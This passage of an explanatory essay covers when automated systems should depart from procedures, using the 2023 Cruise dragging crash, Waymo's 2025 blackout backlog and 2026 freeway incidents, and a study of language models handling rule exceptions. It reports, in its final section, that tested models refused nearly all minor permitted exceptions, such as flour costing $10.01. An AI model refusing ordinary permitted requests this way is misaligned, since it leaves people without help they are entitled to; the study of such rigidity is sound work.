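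Engineers could also stop the penalty from lowering a score below that of the worst possible outcome. An untried action could then never score lower than certain disaster, and any real chance of survival would favour it. This matches the condition for departing from a procedure, p·B > (1−p)·C, when C is close to zero. But the worst possible outcome has to include harm to other people, because a car that is certain to hit a wall could still make things worse by swerving into a crowd.

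*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) drops the penalty. It takes a Bayesian approach, which treats each model in the ensemble as a possible description of the world, and includes a proof that this can have an advantage over conservatism. In general, as a Bayesian agent acts, it can shift its belief towards the models whose predictions come true.

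An agent with an ensemble of models and time to spare could experiment, as Haynes did with the throttles on United 232. It could try a small, reversible action, check which model predicted the result, and then act more boldly. That requires at least one model to be roughly right about the damaged machine, which is unlikely if all of them learned only from undamaged ones. NASA's throttle controller avoided this problem because its designers started from the physics of flight.

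## Cruise, October 2023: a pull-over manoeuvre drags a pedestrian

A cautious system needs a safe action to take when it is unsure, and its designers usually choose that action in advance. An automated car normally stops where it is or pulls over. On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It then pulled over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

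### What the standard requires

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard for levels of driving automation, defines the minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 4, which includes driverless robotaxis, the car must be able to reach this condition without human help. Depending on the failure and the surroundings, it may stop in its lane, leave the lane before stopping, or drive back to a depot.

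Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a "minimal risk condition", despite its name, need not carry the lowest possible risk. For someone already lying under a car, the main danger is the car's next movement.

Pulling over was made the usual response for good reasons. Other drivers may run into a car that stops in a traffic lane, and the stopped car can block ambulances. In an article on the standard, Stanford CIS (2022), a centre for internet law, argued that a car should be expected to stop outside the active lane unless the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it. Otherwise a system that could only stop where it was would always meet the definition, and Level 4 would be no different from Level 3, where a human must be ready to take over. But the article considers a car that loses its sensors when it hits a deer and cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is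 clear. Stopping in the lane might then be the best it can do, even though the article would count this as a failure of the driving system.

San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over in response to such criticism, but this is a guess.

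### The collision

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published the two reports together. Stanford CIS (2024) cautions that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Exponent's findings against Cruise are therefore more persuasive than those in the company's favour.

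The table combines Exponent's timings with a few that Koopman took from its graphs. Zero is the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing against the signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the next one | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops because oncoming traffic blocks her way | 15 mph |
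| −2.9 | A Nissan in that lane hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
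| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car | Moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers a fault response | Moving |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, with a rear wheel on her legs | 0 |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have narrowly avoided her if the software had commanded braking when she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The software commanded braking 0.53 seconds later, after the car had covered about two thirds of the distance to her. Some delay is inevitable, and software that brakes on weaker evidence will also brake unnecessarily more often.

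The robotaxi had earlier chances to slow down. It accelerated the whole time she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to reduce speed for a pedestrian on a crossing. The software also predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that the two might collide.

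### A frontal impact recorded as a side impact

The first of three failures after the impact was in perception. Cruise's software had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, but it began to lose her after the Nissan hit her. The software worked out where a collision had happened from the positions it had tracked just beforehand. By then the car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

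Exponent found that after a collision, the software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a possible person. It therefore treated the pedestrian as a possible person at this stage, but the rule it applied for such side impacts still allowed the car to drive on.

### A fallback chosen by the wrong label

The software would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact. Because it had wrongly labelled the collision a side impact, it chose a milder response called an outermost lane stop, in which the car moves to the lane nearest the kerb. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on Cruise's map, so the software did not treat the position as a suitable place to stop. According to Exponent, the car would probably have stayed still if either the impact label or the map had been right.

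The pull-over was a procedure that the software followed in a situation it did not fit, like the in-flight checklist that an airline crew used while taxiing. The choice also depended on a single label, with no allowance for how bad the result would be if the label was wrong. A hypothetical example shows why that matters. Suppose the harms, in arbitrary units, are:

| Action | Nobody underneath | Person underneath |
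|---|---|---|
| Pull over | 1 | 100 |
| Stay still | 2 | 2 |

Let q be the chance that someone is under the car. The expected harm of pulling over is (1−q) + 100q, and the harm of staying is 2, so pulling over is better only when

1 + 99q < 2

or when q is below about 1 per cent. A system that was 90 per cent sure nobody was underneath should therefore stay where it is, even though the most likely label favours pulling over.

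### No check before moving

The robotaxi stood still for only a twentieth of a second. It had requested remote assistance, meaning advice from a remote human, but did not wait for an answer. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. According to notes from Cruise's own interviews, one of them had seen the pedestrian land on the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel could not interview these workers, so the evidence is second-hand. It does suggest that if the car had needed a person's approval to move, that person would have had good reason to refuse.

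Koopman argues that Cruise should at least have required such approval after a probable collision with a pedestrian. The car could have waited a few seconds for approval and still pulled over, but nobody could undo the dragging.

The car had other clues that something was wrong. Running over the pedestrian set off the anti-lock brakes, and her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them.

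The car finally stopped when a check for mechanical faults found that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. Without that check, the pull-over could have continued for up to 100 feet. Cruise ranked faults by how well the car could still drive. The car would pull over at the roadside for a moderate fault and stop quickly in its lane for the most serious. That ranking is sensible for a broken sensor or computer, but a car can be unsafe to move even when nothing in it is broken.

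### What a human driver would have done

Exponent gives two separate judgements about human drivers, and it is much firmer about the second.

The first is that a reasonable driver would "likely" not have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent cites research in which drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. By its stopping calculation, the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, or about 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. Only the quickest drivers would have managed that, so "likely" is about right. But Exponent also writes that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with the same calculation, by which the software had about 2.1 seconds to start braking.

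Exponent's second judgement is that an alert and attentive driver would have known there had been an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". Exponent states this without hedging and repeats it in its summary and conclusions. It cites no experiment or accident data, so this is an expert opinion about careful drivers, not an estimate of how many people would have stayed where they were. The Nissan's driver, for instance, stopped briefly and then fled. The opinion is still convincing, because it counts against the company that paid for the analysis, and because a driver who had seen someone land on the bonnet and felt the wheel go over her would hardly need more evidence.

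This skill is much more ordinary than steering an airliner with its engines. The driver only has to notice that something is badly wrong, stay still and look. But a system trained by imitation might not learn it, because very few recorded drives include a collision with a pedestrian.

### The recall

Cruise's first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, described the collision but left out the pull-over and the dragging, which engineers most needed to study. Some employees thought the form asked only about the collision, although its instructions also called for details of what happened afterwards. Anyone building a dataset from those two reports would have missed the fallback's failure.

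Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect as the car pulling over when it should stay still, and says this could occur when a pedestrian is low on the ground in the car's path. As a remedy, Cruise updated the collision detection subsystem, which detects a collision and chooses the response. According to Cruise, a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October.

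The company estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total. If such collisions happen at random once every M miles on average, the chance of at least one in m miles is

1 − e^(−m/M)

Over 5 million miles, the chance of such an accident is 39 per cent at the higher rate and 5 per cent at the lower one, so the accident was not especially surprising if the true rate was near the higher end.

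Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the accident an "edge case" the day after it happened. He and the chief operating officer decided the evidence did not justify grounding the fleet. But an event that is very rare per mile can happen fairly often across a fleet. If each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, then by Cruise's estimate the fleet would have one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

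### Did the update repair the general fault?

The published evidence supports only a narrow claim about the software update. Cruise reported that the updated car would have behaved correctly in the accident that prompted the update, which is the minimum requirement for a fix. It also ran extensive simulations of comparable situations, but it describes these as a way to find out when the original fault could recur, not as a test of the new software. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) lists the cause of the defect as "NR", meaning not reported.

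A better test would be to change the circumstances and see whether the car still stays put. The table is based on the assumption that the update improved only how the software locates an impact.

| Situation | Would the car stay still? |
|---|---|
| A person lies in front of the car, as on 2 October | Yes, according to Cruise |
| The side of the car hits a person, who then falls underneath | Not if the rule for side impacts still allows a pull-over |
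| The car stops because of a sensor fault, and someone crawls under it | No, because there is no collision to detect |
| A fallen power line lies between the car and the kerb | Not unless another part of the software recognises the danger |

Cruise may have changed more than this. For example, it might have programmed the car to stay still after any collision with something that might be a person, which would also cover the second case. But neither recall document mentions a check for people under the car, a wait for remote approval or a correction to the map. The day after the accident, Cruise's engineers and safety staff had discussed a broader fix to help the car detect people underneath it.

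Further driving could have shown how well the update worked, but Cruise has since ceased operations. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the federal investigation, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise's software was no longer on public roads. Only five of the 2,759 reports the agency had analysed involved a collision between a Cruise car and a pedestrian, far too few to show how the software would behave after other kinds of impact.

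Standards bodies have been working on how automated cars choose between fallbacks. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* classifies the manoeuvres that bring a car to a minimal risk condition and gives basic principles for deciding which of them the car can perform in a given situation. SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) adds common terms for the ways a driverless vehicle can be stopped. More fallbacks help only if the car's software assesses its situation correctly, and Cruise's software already had an emergency stop available when it selected the pull-over.

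A more general repair would be to treat the fallback like any other manoeuvre that might hurt someone. After contact with what might be a person, the car would stay still until a sensor or a remote worker confirmed that the space around and beneath it was clear. This would have prevented the dragging even with the wrong impact label and the faulty map. It would also leave more cars blocking lanes while they waited, and it would need exceptions, because a car stopped on a railway crossing or beside a fire may have to move before anyone can be sure that moving is safe.

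## Waymo, 2025 and 2026: cars that wait for human help

A rule that keeps a robotaxi stopped until a person approves its next move works only if someone answers promptly. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led many of Waymo's driverless cars to request approval at about the same time, and the staff answering them fell behind. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had made the opposite mistake and kept driving where they should have stopped.

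### Who decides

Waymo's software drives the car. When the right way to proceed is unclear, it sends a query to a remote assistance agent, who replies with information or suggests an action. Futurism quotes the company's head of operations describing the reply as advice that the system "can decide to use or reject".

In 2026, Senator Markey's office investigated seven operators of automated vehicles. All seven claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous suggestions from human helpers, but the office said that an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

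Only Waymo's Event Response Team could move a stopped car remotely, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The team works in the United States, handles crashes and deals with the police. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, Waymo said its staff had never moved a robotaxi this way in its American road operations.

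In the same month, Waymo (2026) had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Half of them worked in Arizona or Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. One person can look after that many cars because most cars need no help most of the time.

### The blackout of December 2025

The power cut began with a fire at an electrical substation and affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo (2026) gave the state's utilities regulator this account of the day:

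| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 | Some traffic lights go dark, and the cars cross these junctions without notable trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers take longer |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and hurries to park its cars or bring them in |
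| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

The cars had a sound procedure for dark traffic lights, which was to treat the junction as a four-way stop. The trouble came from a second procedure, in which the software sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that it was safe to cross. The car then had to wait for a reply before going ahead, even though the software could reject the agent's answer.

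Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution". The checks had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or longer and that California counts as needing outside help. More than 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. The count includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic, so some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals. Even if dark signals had caused every stop, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four successful crossings.

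Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise accident, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That is mostly fair, since the cars could handle the junctions and the company had not prepared for so many questions. But the software also set no limit on how long a car would wait, and a better design could have compensated for the shortage of staff.

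Before Waymo published its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's account confirms a backlog of requests but doesn't rule out the other two causes. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars are stuck in a line and an agent answers the last one first, none can move. The agent therefore needs to see which car is blocking the rest, and a system that handles each car separately may not show that.

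### Delayed ambulances and fire crews

On 2 March 2026, San Francisco's supervisors held a hearing on the blackout. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency crews moved at least two of the cars themselves. City officials said Waymo's response to emergency services and city staff was unacceptably slow, and in one case took almost an hour. The surge in requests also delayed answers on the hotline for emergency crews.

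SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That is probably the number of stops, since Waymo reported only 829 cars in the area.

Waymo apologised at the hearing, but its representatives declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff it had per car, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. In January, the company had told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the state's new rules needed to address, which is hard to reconcile with a 40-minute ambulance delay.

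An emergency worker can move a robotaxi quickly if someone at the company answers. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer in Austin, Texas, who had to move a Waymo during the response to a shooting. He got into the car after about 30 seconds, then took nearly a minute, with Waymo's help, to switch off the automated driving and drive the car into a parking garage. The episode lasted less than three minutes, according to Waymo, but it left the police with one fewer officer for the response during that time.

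### How the queue grows

A small shortage of staff can produce long waits. Let a be the number of requests that arrive each minute and s the number that staff can answer. If a is larger than s, then after t minutes

requests waiting = (a − s)·t

wait for a new request = (a − s)·t / s

Suppose that 100 requests arrive each minute and staff clear 80. After 30 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 7.5 minutes. If requests then fall to 60 a minute, the staff will need another 30 minutes to clear the backlog. These numbers are hypothetical, because Waymo's filing gives no request rates or waiting times. Seventy agents would have to average less than 53 seconds per request to clear 80 a minute.

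The formula assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however many cars are waiting. In a fleet of fixed size, the rate would fall as more cars waited, because a waiting car can't reach another dark signal. Suppose 829 cars send 100 requests a minute when all of them are moving. The queue then stops growing at about 166 cars, because the other 663 send only 80 requests a minute, and each wait settles at about two minutes. That is much shorter than 7.5 minutes, but a fifth of the fleet is stopped in the road at any moment. If those cars cause jams, the moving cars may also need help more often.

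On an ordinary day, cars need help for unrelated reasons, so their requests spread out. If 1,000 cars each have a 1 per cent chance of asking for help in a given minute, staff receive an average of ten requests a minute. They receive more than 20 in fewer than one minute out of 500, so a team that can answer 20 a minute will almost never fall behind.

In a blackout, every car may need help for the same reason. If the blackout raises each car's chance of requesting help to 10 per cent, 100 requests arrive each minute and the same team can answer only a fifth of them. The emergency may also slow the answers, perhaps by disrupting the mobile network. A company could employ five times as many agents, but most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day.

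The theory of asking for help assumes that a mentor is always available, but in a fleet, each car that asks makes the mentor less available to the others. When a human agent answers within a few seconds, asking causes almost no delay, so even a very small chance of a mistake justifies it. When cars have to queue for an answer, asking delays the car, lengthens the wait for other cars, and holds up the traffic behind it, which may include an ambulance. A rule that makes a car always ask in the same circumstances doesn't account for these added delays.

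### What Waymo changed

Waymo has set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces requests. At the hearing, the company described further training for its emergency hotline staff and a way to handle the most urgent problems first.

In Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026), Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas said that the usual safeguard was counterproductive in the blackout and that a car should sometimes "trust its opinion and proceed" even if nobody has replied. At a dark signal, that means treating the junction as a four-way stop and yielding to other traffic.

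This is a sensible fix for dark signals, because the cars had already shown thousands of times that they could cross them, but it would be a poor rule for every case where a car's request for help goes unanswered. The Cruise robotaxi did not wait for a reply after it hit a pedestrian, and it dragged her along the road. Engineers have to decide separately for each type of situation whether a car should proceed without an answer, based on how much harm its next movement could do.

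The changes also leave other problems that can affect many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and needed towing. Nobody was hurt. Marking a region as blacked out would probably not have helped, because congestion had trapped the cars.

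### Cars that drove on

In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway driving after several of its robotaxis drove into sections closed for construction. The company then filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents. By late July, its robotaxis were starting to use freeways again (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway because its cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment, which posed an "imminent hazard" to the public. The order took effect on 11 November. Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that its cars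 hit nothing.

The order also followed an incident on Interstate 280 on 6 November. Highway patrol officers were holding back traffic to clear debris, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes how a Waymo approached the stopped cars and began looking for a way around them. It edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and paused. The officers closed the gap, and the robotaxi went back into line. Going around stopped vehicles is often right on a city street, where someone may have double-parked, but here it would have taken the robotaxi past a police line and towards debris.

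KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV had already imposed restrictions after the incidents in May, and that Waymo had made corrections. The corrections may have made incursions rarer, but they did not prevent three cars from entering the same closure. Like the software update after the Cruise accident, they needed testing on closures different from those that prompted them.

Adjusting how readily Waymo's cars ask for help may not fix both their apparent overcaution in December 2025 and their apparent boldness in November 2026. Suppose the software asks for help whenever it estimates less than a 95 per cent chance that its plan is right. At a dark signal it estimates 90 per cent and is correct, so it asks unnecessarily. At a closed freeway lane it wrongly estimates a 97 per cent chance that the lane is open, so it drives in. Lowering the threshold to 85 per cent ends the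 unnecessary questions but does nothing about the closure. Raising it to 98 per cent catches the closure but produces even more questions in a blackout. Whatever the threshold, the software has to become better at recognising closures. Alternatively, the cars may have asked for help on Route 101 and received bad advice, in which case the staff would be partly at fault.

Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere after the order, although the DMV has authority only in California. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars still use ordinary streets. Waymo also plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

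The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. In mid-November the order was in force and the DMV had given no timetable for ending it. The order appears to have remained in force in early December.

### The San Diego crossing

On 17 November 2026, a driverless Waymo stopped on trolley tracks at a crossing in downtown San Diego. With the gates down, the warning lights flashing and a train approaching, the car reversed through a gate arm and cleared the tracks. It damaged the barrier, but there is no report that a train hit it. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, bases its account on press reports.

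Neither press reports nor official statements have established who or what chose to reverse the car, though it looks as if a machine broke a rule to escape an emergency. The software may have reversed the car on its own or on an agent's advice. The Event Response Team may also have moved it, which would have departed from the practice Waymo described in February. If Waymo's engineers had already written a rule for a car trapped between crossing gates, the software was following a procedure rather than improvising.

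The exit was probably a good decision, whoever chose it. A broken gate arm is minor compared with a collision between a trolley and a car. If a collision would be 1,000 times as bad as the damage from reversing, then reversing is better whenever the chance of a collision is above 0.1 per cent. Reversing could have done more harm if people or cars had been close behind, and driving forwards might have been better if the way ahead was clear.

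Stopping on the tracks was a separate decision and almost certainly a bad one, unless something forced the car to stop. The cause of the stop is still unknown. If engineers labelled the whole recording a success for training, they would also reward the stop. They should judge the two actions separately and teach the model to wait before the crossing until there is room on the other side.

A car approaching a railroad crossing can face conflicting risks. On 7 March 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped between the gate and the tracks, and a train passed without hitting it. BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* reports Waymo's explanation that the lights had only just begun to flash, and that braking hard enough to stop before the gate risked a collision from behind. This is plausible, but it is the company's own account, and the car still ended up in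 a more dangerous place than either side of the crossing.

### What the crash record leaves out

Waymo claims that its driverless cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injuries than human-driven vehicles, and Potter repeats these figures in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. If the figures are right and compare driving on similar roads in similar conditions, no plausible number of blocked junctions would outweigh that benefit. But they depend on how Waymo estimated the human crash rate.

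But the figures could not have shown the problems described here. None of the freeway incidents in November involved a reported crash, and the delay to the ambulance would not count as one even if the patient had died because of it. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that also found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, while company data showed fewer serious crashes.

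A rate per mile also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Suppose one fleet has 800 long stops spread over a year and another has 800 in a single evening. Their yearly averages are the same, but only the second fleet is likely to block both a fire engine's route and its alternative. A regulator would therefore need to know the largest number of cars stuck at one time and how long each was stuck, as well as the average.

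### Proposals from officials and critics

Days after the blackout, San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie asked for a direct line to Waymo and wanted the company to contact the city before the city had to complain, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). At the March hearing, officials said that moving stuck robotaxis was not the city's job, and Waymo's representatives acknowledged this. The supervisors asked the company and city agencies to develop shared plans for major emergencies, with the help of a federal grant.

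A California law, AB 1777, also covers how robotaxis and emergency crews should deal with each other. City officials expect Waymo to follow the law's communication protocols and to respect geofences, digital boundaries that keep its cars away from an emergency scene. A geofence could have kept more cars away from the substation fire, but it would not by itself have freed a car already waiting there for an answer.

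Murga (2026) reports in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that, after the trolley incident and the freeway order, transportation officials in San Diego called for more local control over where and how the cars operate. Local officials know their own crossings and fire stations, but a company would find it harder to build different rules for every city into its software.

Senator Markey planned a federal bill on where remote staff may work, what qualifications they need, how much delay the connection may have and what companies must report. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the blackout showed the need to regulate remote assistance. But better-qualified staff with faster connections would still have fallen behind in December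 2025 if there had been too few of them. To address the backlog, a rule would have to cover capacity, for instance by requiring companies to show what their cars do when requests suddenly rise tenfold.

Smith comes closest to this. He wants companies, regulators and local officials to plan together for lost communications, for overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews, and for cities that depend on robotaxis. He has also pressed for a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. He thinks a car arguably belongs at Level 3, not Level 4, if it pauses in a traffic lane to wait for help where a human driver would not pause. Under that standard, a company could not describe its cars as fully driverless if they needed a prompt human response to get out of the way.

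## Language models and company rules: learning when to make an exception

Language models are systems that learn to produce text from large amounts of it. Companies use them as agents that answer customers, change bookings and edit software. Like the robotaxis at dark traffic lights, these agents follow rules whose writers did not foresee every case. The stakes are usually lower than on the road. Researchers can also give the same awkward case to hundreds of people, and to a model a thousand times, and compare the answers.

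### Ten rules and 303 people

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) wrote ten short scenarios, each with a rule and a request that breaks it. Each request had six versions, which differed in how far they broke the rule or how good the reason was. The table shows the versions that people refused most and least often.

| Scenario | Rule | Refused most | Refused least |
|---|---|---|---|
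| Shirt return | Only in original condition | Arrived ripped in half | Arrived fraying |
| University admission | Test score of at least 1000 | 690 | 990 |
| Business loan | Credit score of at least 580 | 279 | 579 |
| Executive's calls | None after 5 pm | Telemarketer | Executive's child |
| Cheap air ticket | No changes | Father leaving on holiday | Father entering a hospice |
| Red light | Stop | Someone ahead shivered | Someone ahead fainted |
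| Immediate food aid | Monthly income of $150 or less | $400 | $151 |
| Student's paper | Due at noon | 10:30 pm | 2:30 pm |
| Pizza delivery | Within 10 miles | 25 miles | 10.01 miles |
| Flour for a friend | Pay no more than $10 | $25 | $10.01 |

In December 2024, 303 participants in the United States each answered yes or no to one randomly chosen version of every scenario and explained why. Each version received about 50 answers. The researchers put the same 60 questions to 13 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They asked GPT-4o each question 1,000 times, but some of the more expensive models five or ten times.

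Most people made an exception when the violation was tiny or the need was serious. When the flour for a friend's birthday cake cost $10.01, 92.3 per cent bought it. On an otherwise empty road, 83.3 per cent would run the red light to help someone who had fainted on the pavement ahead. But 90.6 per cent refused to send a pizza 15 miles beyond the delivery area, and about 40 per cent refused even when the customer lived 16 metres beyond it.

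The models refused almost everything, including the flour. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models on all 60 questions. Google's Gemini models were the most flexible, but people were still significantly more lenient on 48 of the 60.

Telling the models to reason from an ethical theory hardly helped. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to judge by consequences, it still turned down the flour at $10.01 because the friend might be upset about the overspending. It also sensibly recommended telling the friend about the price, but the test accepted only yes or no. A real shopper could have phoned the friend, so the study measures how rigid the models are when they must decide alone.

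### Training on people's answers

DiSorbo and colleagues then *fine-tuned* two models, meaning they continued training the finished models on a small set of new examples. Some examples contained only a participant's yes or no, while others also included the participant's explanation and averaged about 18 words.

To measure the effect, the researchers compared refusal rates. Let mᵢ be the share of a model's answers that refuse question i, hᵢ the share of people who refuse it, and n the number of questions. Then

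average gap = (|m₁ − h₁| + |m₂ − h₂| + … + |mₙ − hₙ|) / n

Only 7.7 per cent of people refused the flour at $10.01, so a model that always refuses differs from them by 92.3 percentage points on that question.

| Training | GPT-4o: average gap | Gemini 2.5 Flash: average gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 points | 37.4 points |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
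| Explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

For GPT-4o, 50 answers with explanations per scenario worked much better than 303 without. DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that explanations were critical, because a model has to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. The Gemini results don't support such a general claim. Gemini trained on all 303 answers of each kind, and the answers without explanations brought it slightly closer to people than those with explanations did. The GPT-4o comparison is also uneven. OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets, so the result for answers without explanations covers four scenarios, while the result for answers with explanations covers five, including the flour scenario.

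Explanations may matter most when examples are scarce. That would be useful for rare emergencies, where an engineer may have a handful of cases and an expert who can talk about them, but the evidence here comes from one model.

The last row of the table shows that some of the training carried over to new scenarios. The researchers trained each model on a single scenario, then tested it on the other nine. A model could narrow the gap simply by refusing less often, whatever the request. To rule this out, the researchers compared the models' refusal rates with the human ones under all 720 possible orders of the six versions. The correct order fitted best, so the models had learned to take the seriousness of the violation into account. Gemini came closer to people on new scenarios than on those it had trained on, possibly because the figure combines ten separately trained models, whose errors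 may partly cancel.

In all the new scenarios, though, the question stated the rule, described the violation and asked for a decision. An agent at work has to notice by itself that a case is unusual, and the great majority of its cases are not. A model trained only on exceptions might start to treat ordinary cases as exceptions too. When real exceptions are rare, even a low error rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

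### Agreement is not correctness

A model can lower its average gap by reproducing human disagreement. At 10.01 miles, 59.6 per cent of people accepted the pizza order. A model that always accepts it agrees with the majority but has a gap of about 40 points, while one that randomly accepts it 60 per cent of the time has almost no gap. But the second model treats identical customers differently, which few companies would want.

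The researchers switched off randomness in most of the untrained models but left it on in the trained ones, which may explain some of the improvement. When they switched it off in the trained models too, these models gave nearly the same answer each time to any one question, but still refused much less than before training. GPT-4o trained on bare answers refused 54.2 per cent of requests overall, so the training did make it more flexible.

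The human answers are also a weak standard. The participants were laypeople, and their choices had no consequences. Most approved immediate food aid for a family one dollar over the income limit, but a welfare officer who did the same would have to decide about the next family, at $152, and might be breaking the law. DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may follow the rules more closely. Professional exceptions can be bad too. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overruled, and a model trained to match them would learn their mistakes. To find out whether an exception was right, someone has to follow what happened afterwards, which isn't possible with hypothetical questions.

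The models also all date from 2025 or earlier, so their refusal rates are poor evidence about the agents that companies use in late 2026. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* reports a continuous test in which models act as airline support agents, but it scores how well they follow a policy manual, so a model that never made an exception could do very well on it.

### Prompting instead of training

Fine-tuning takes data and computing power, so Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, tried to get the same flexibility from instructions alone. Khan, an independent researcher, gave GPT-4o a standing prompt with four steps:

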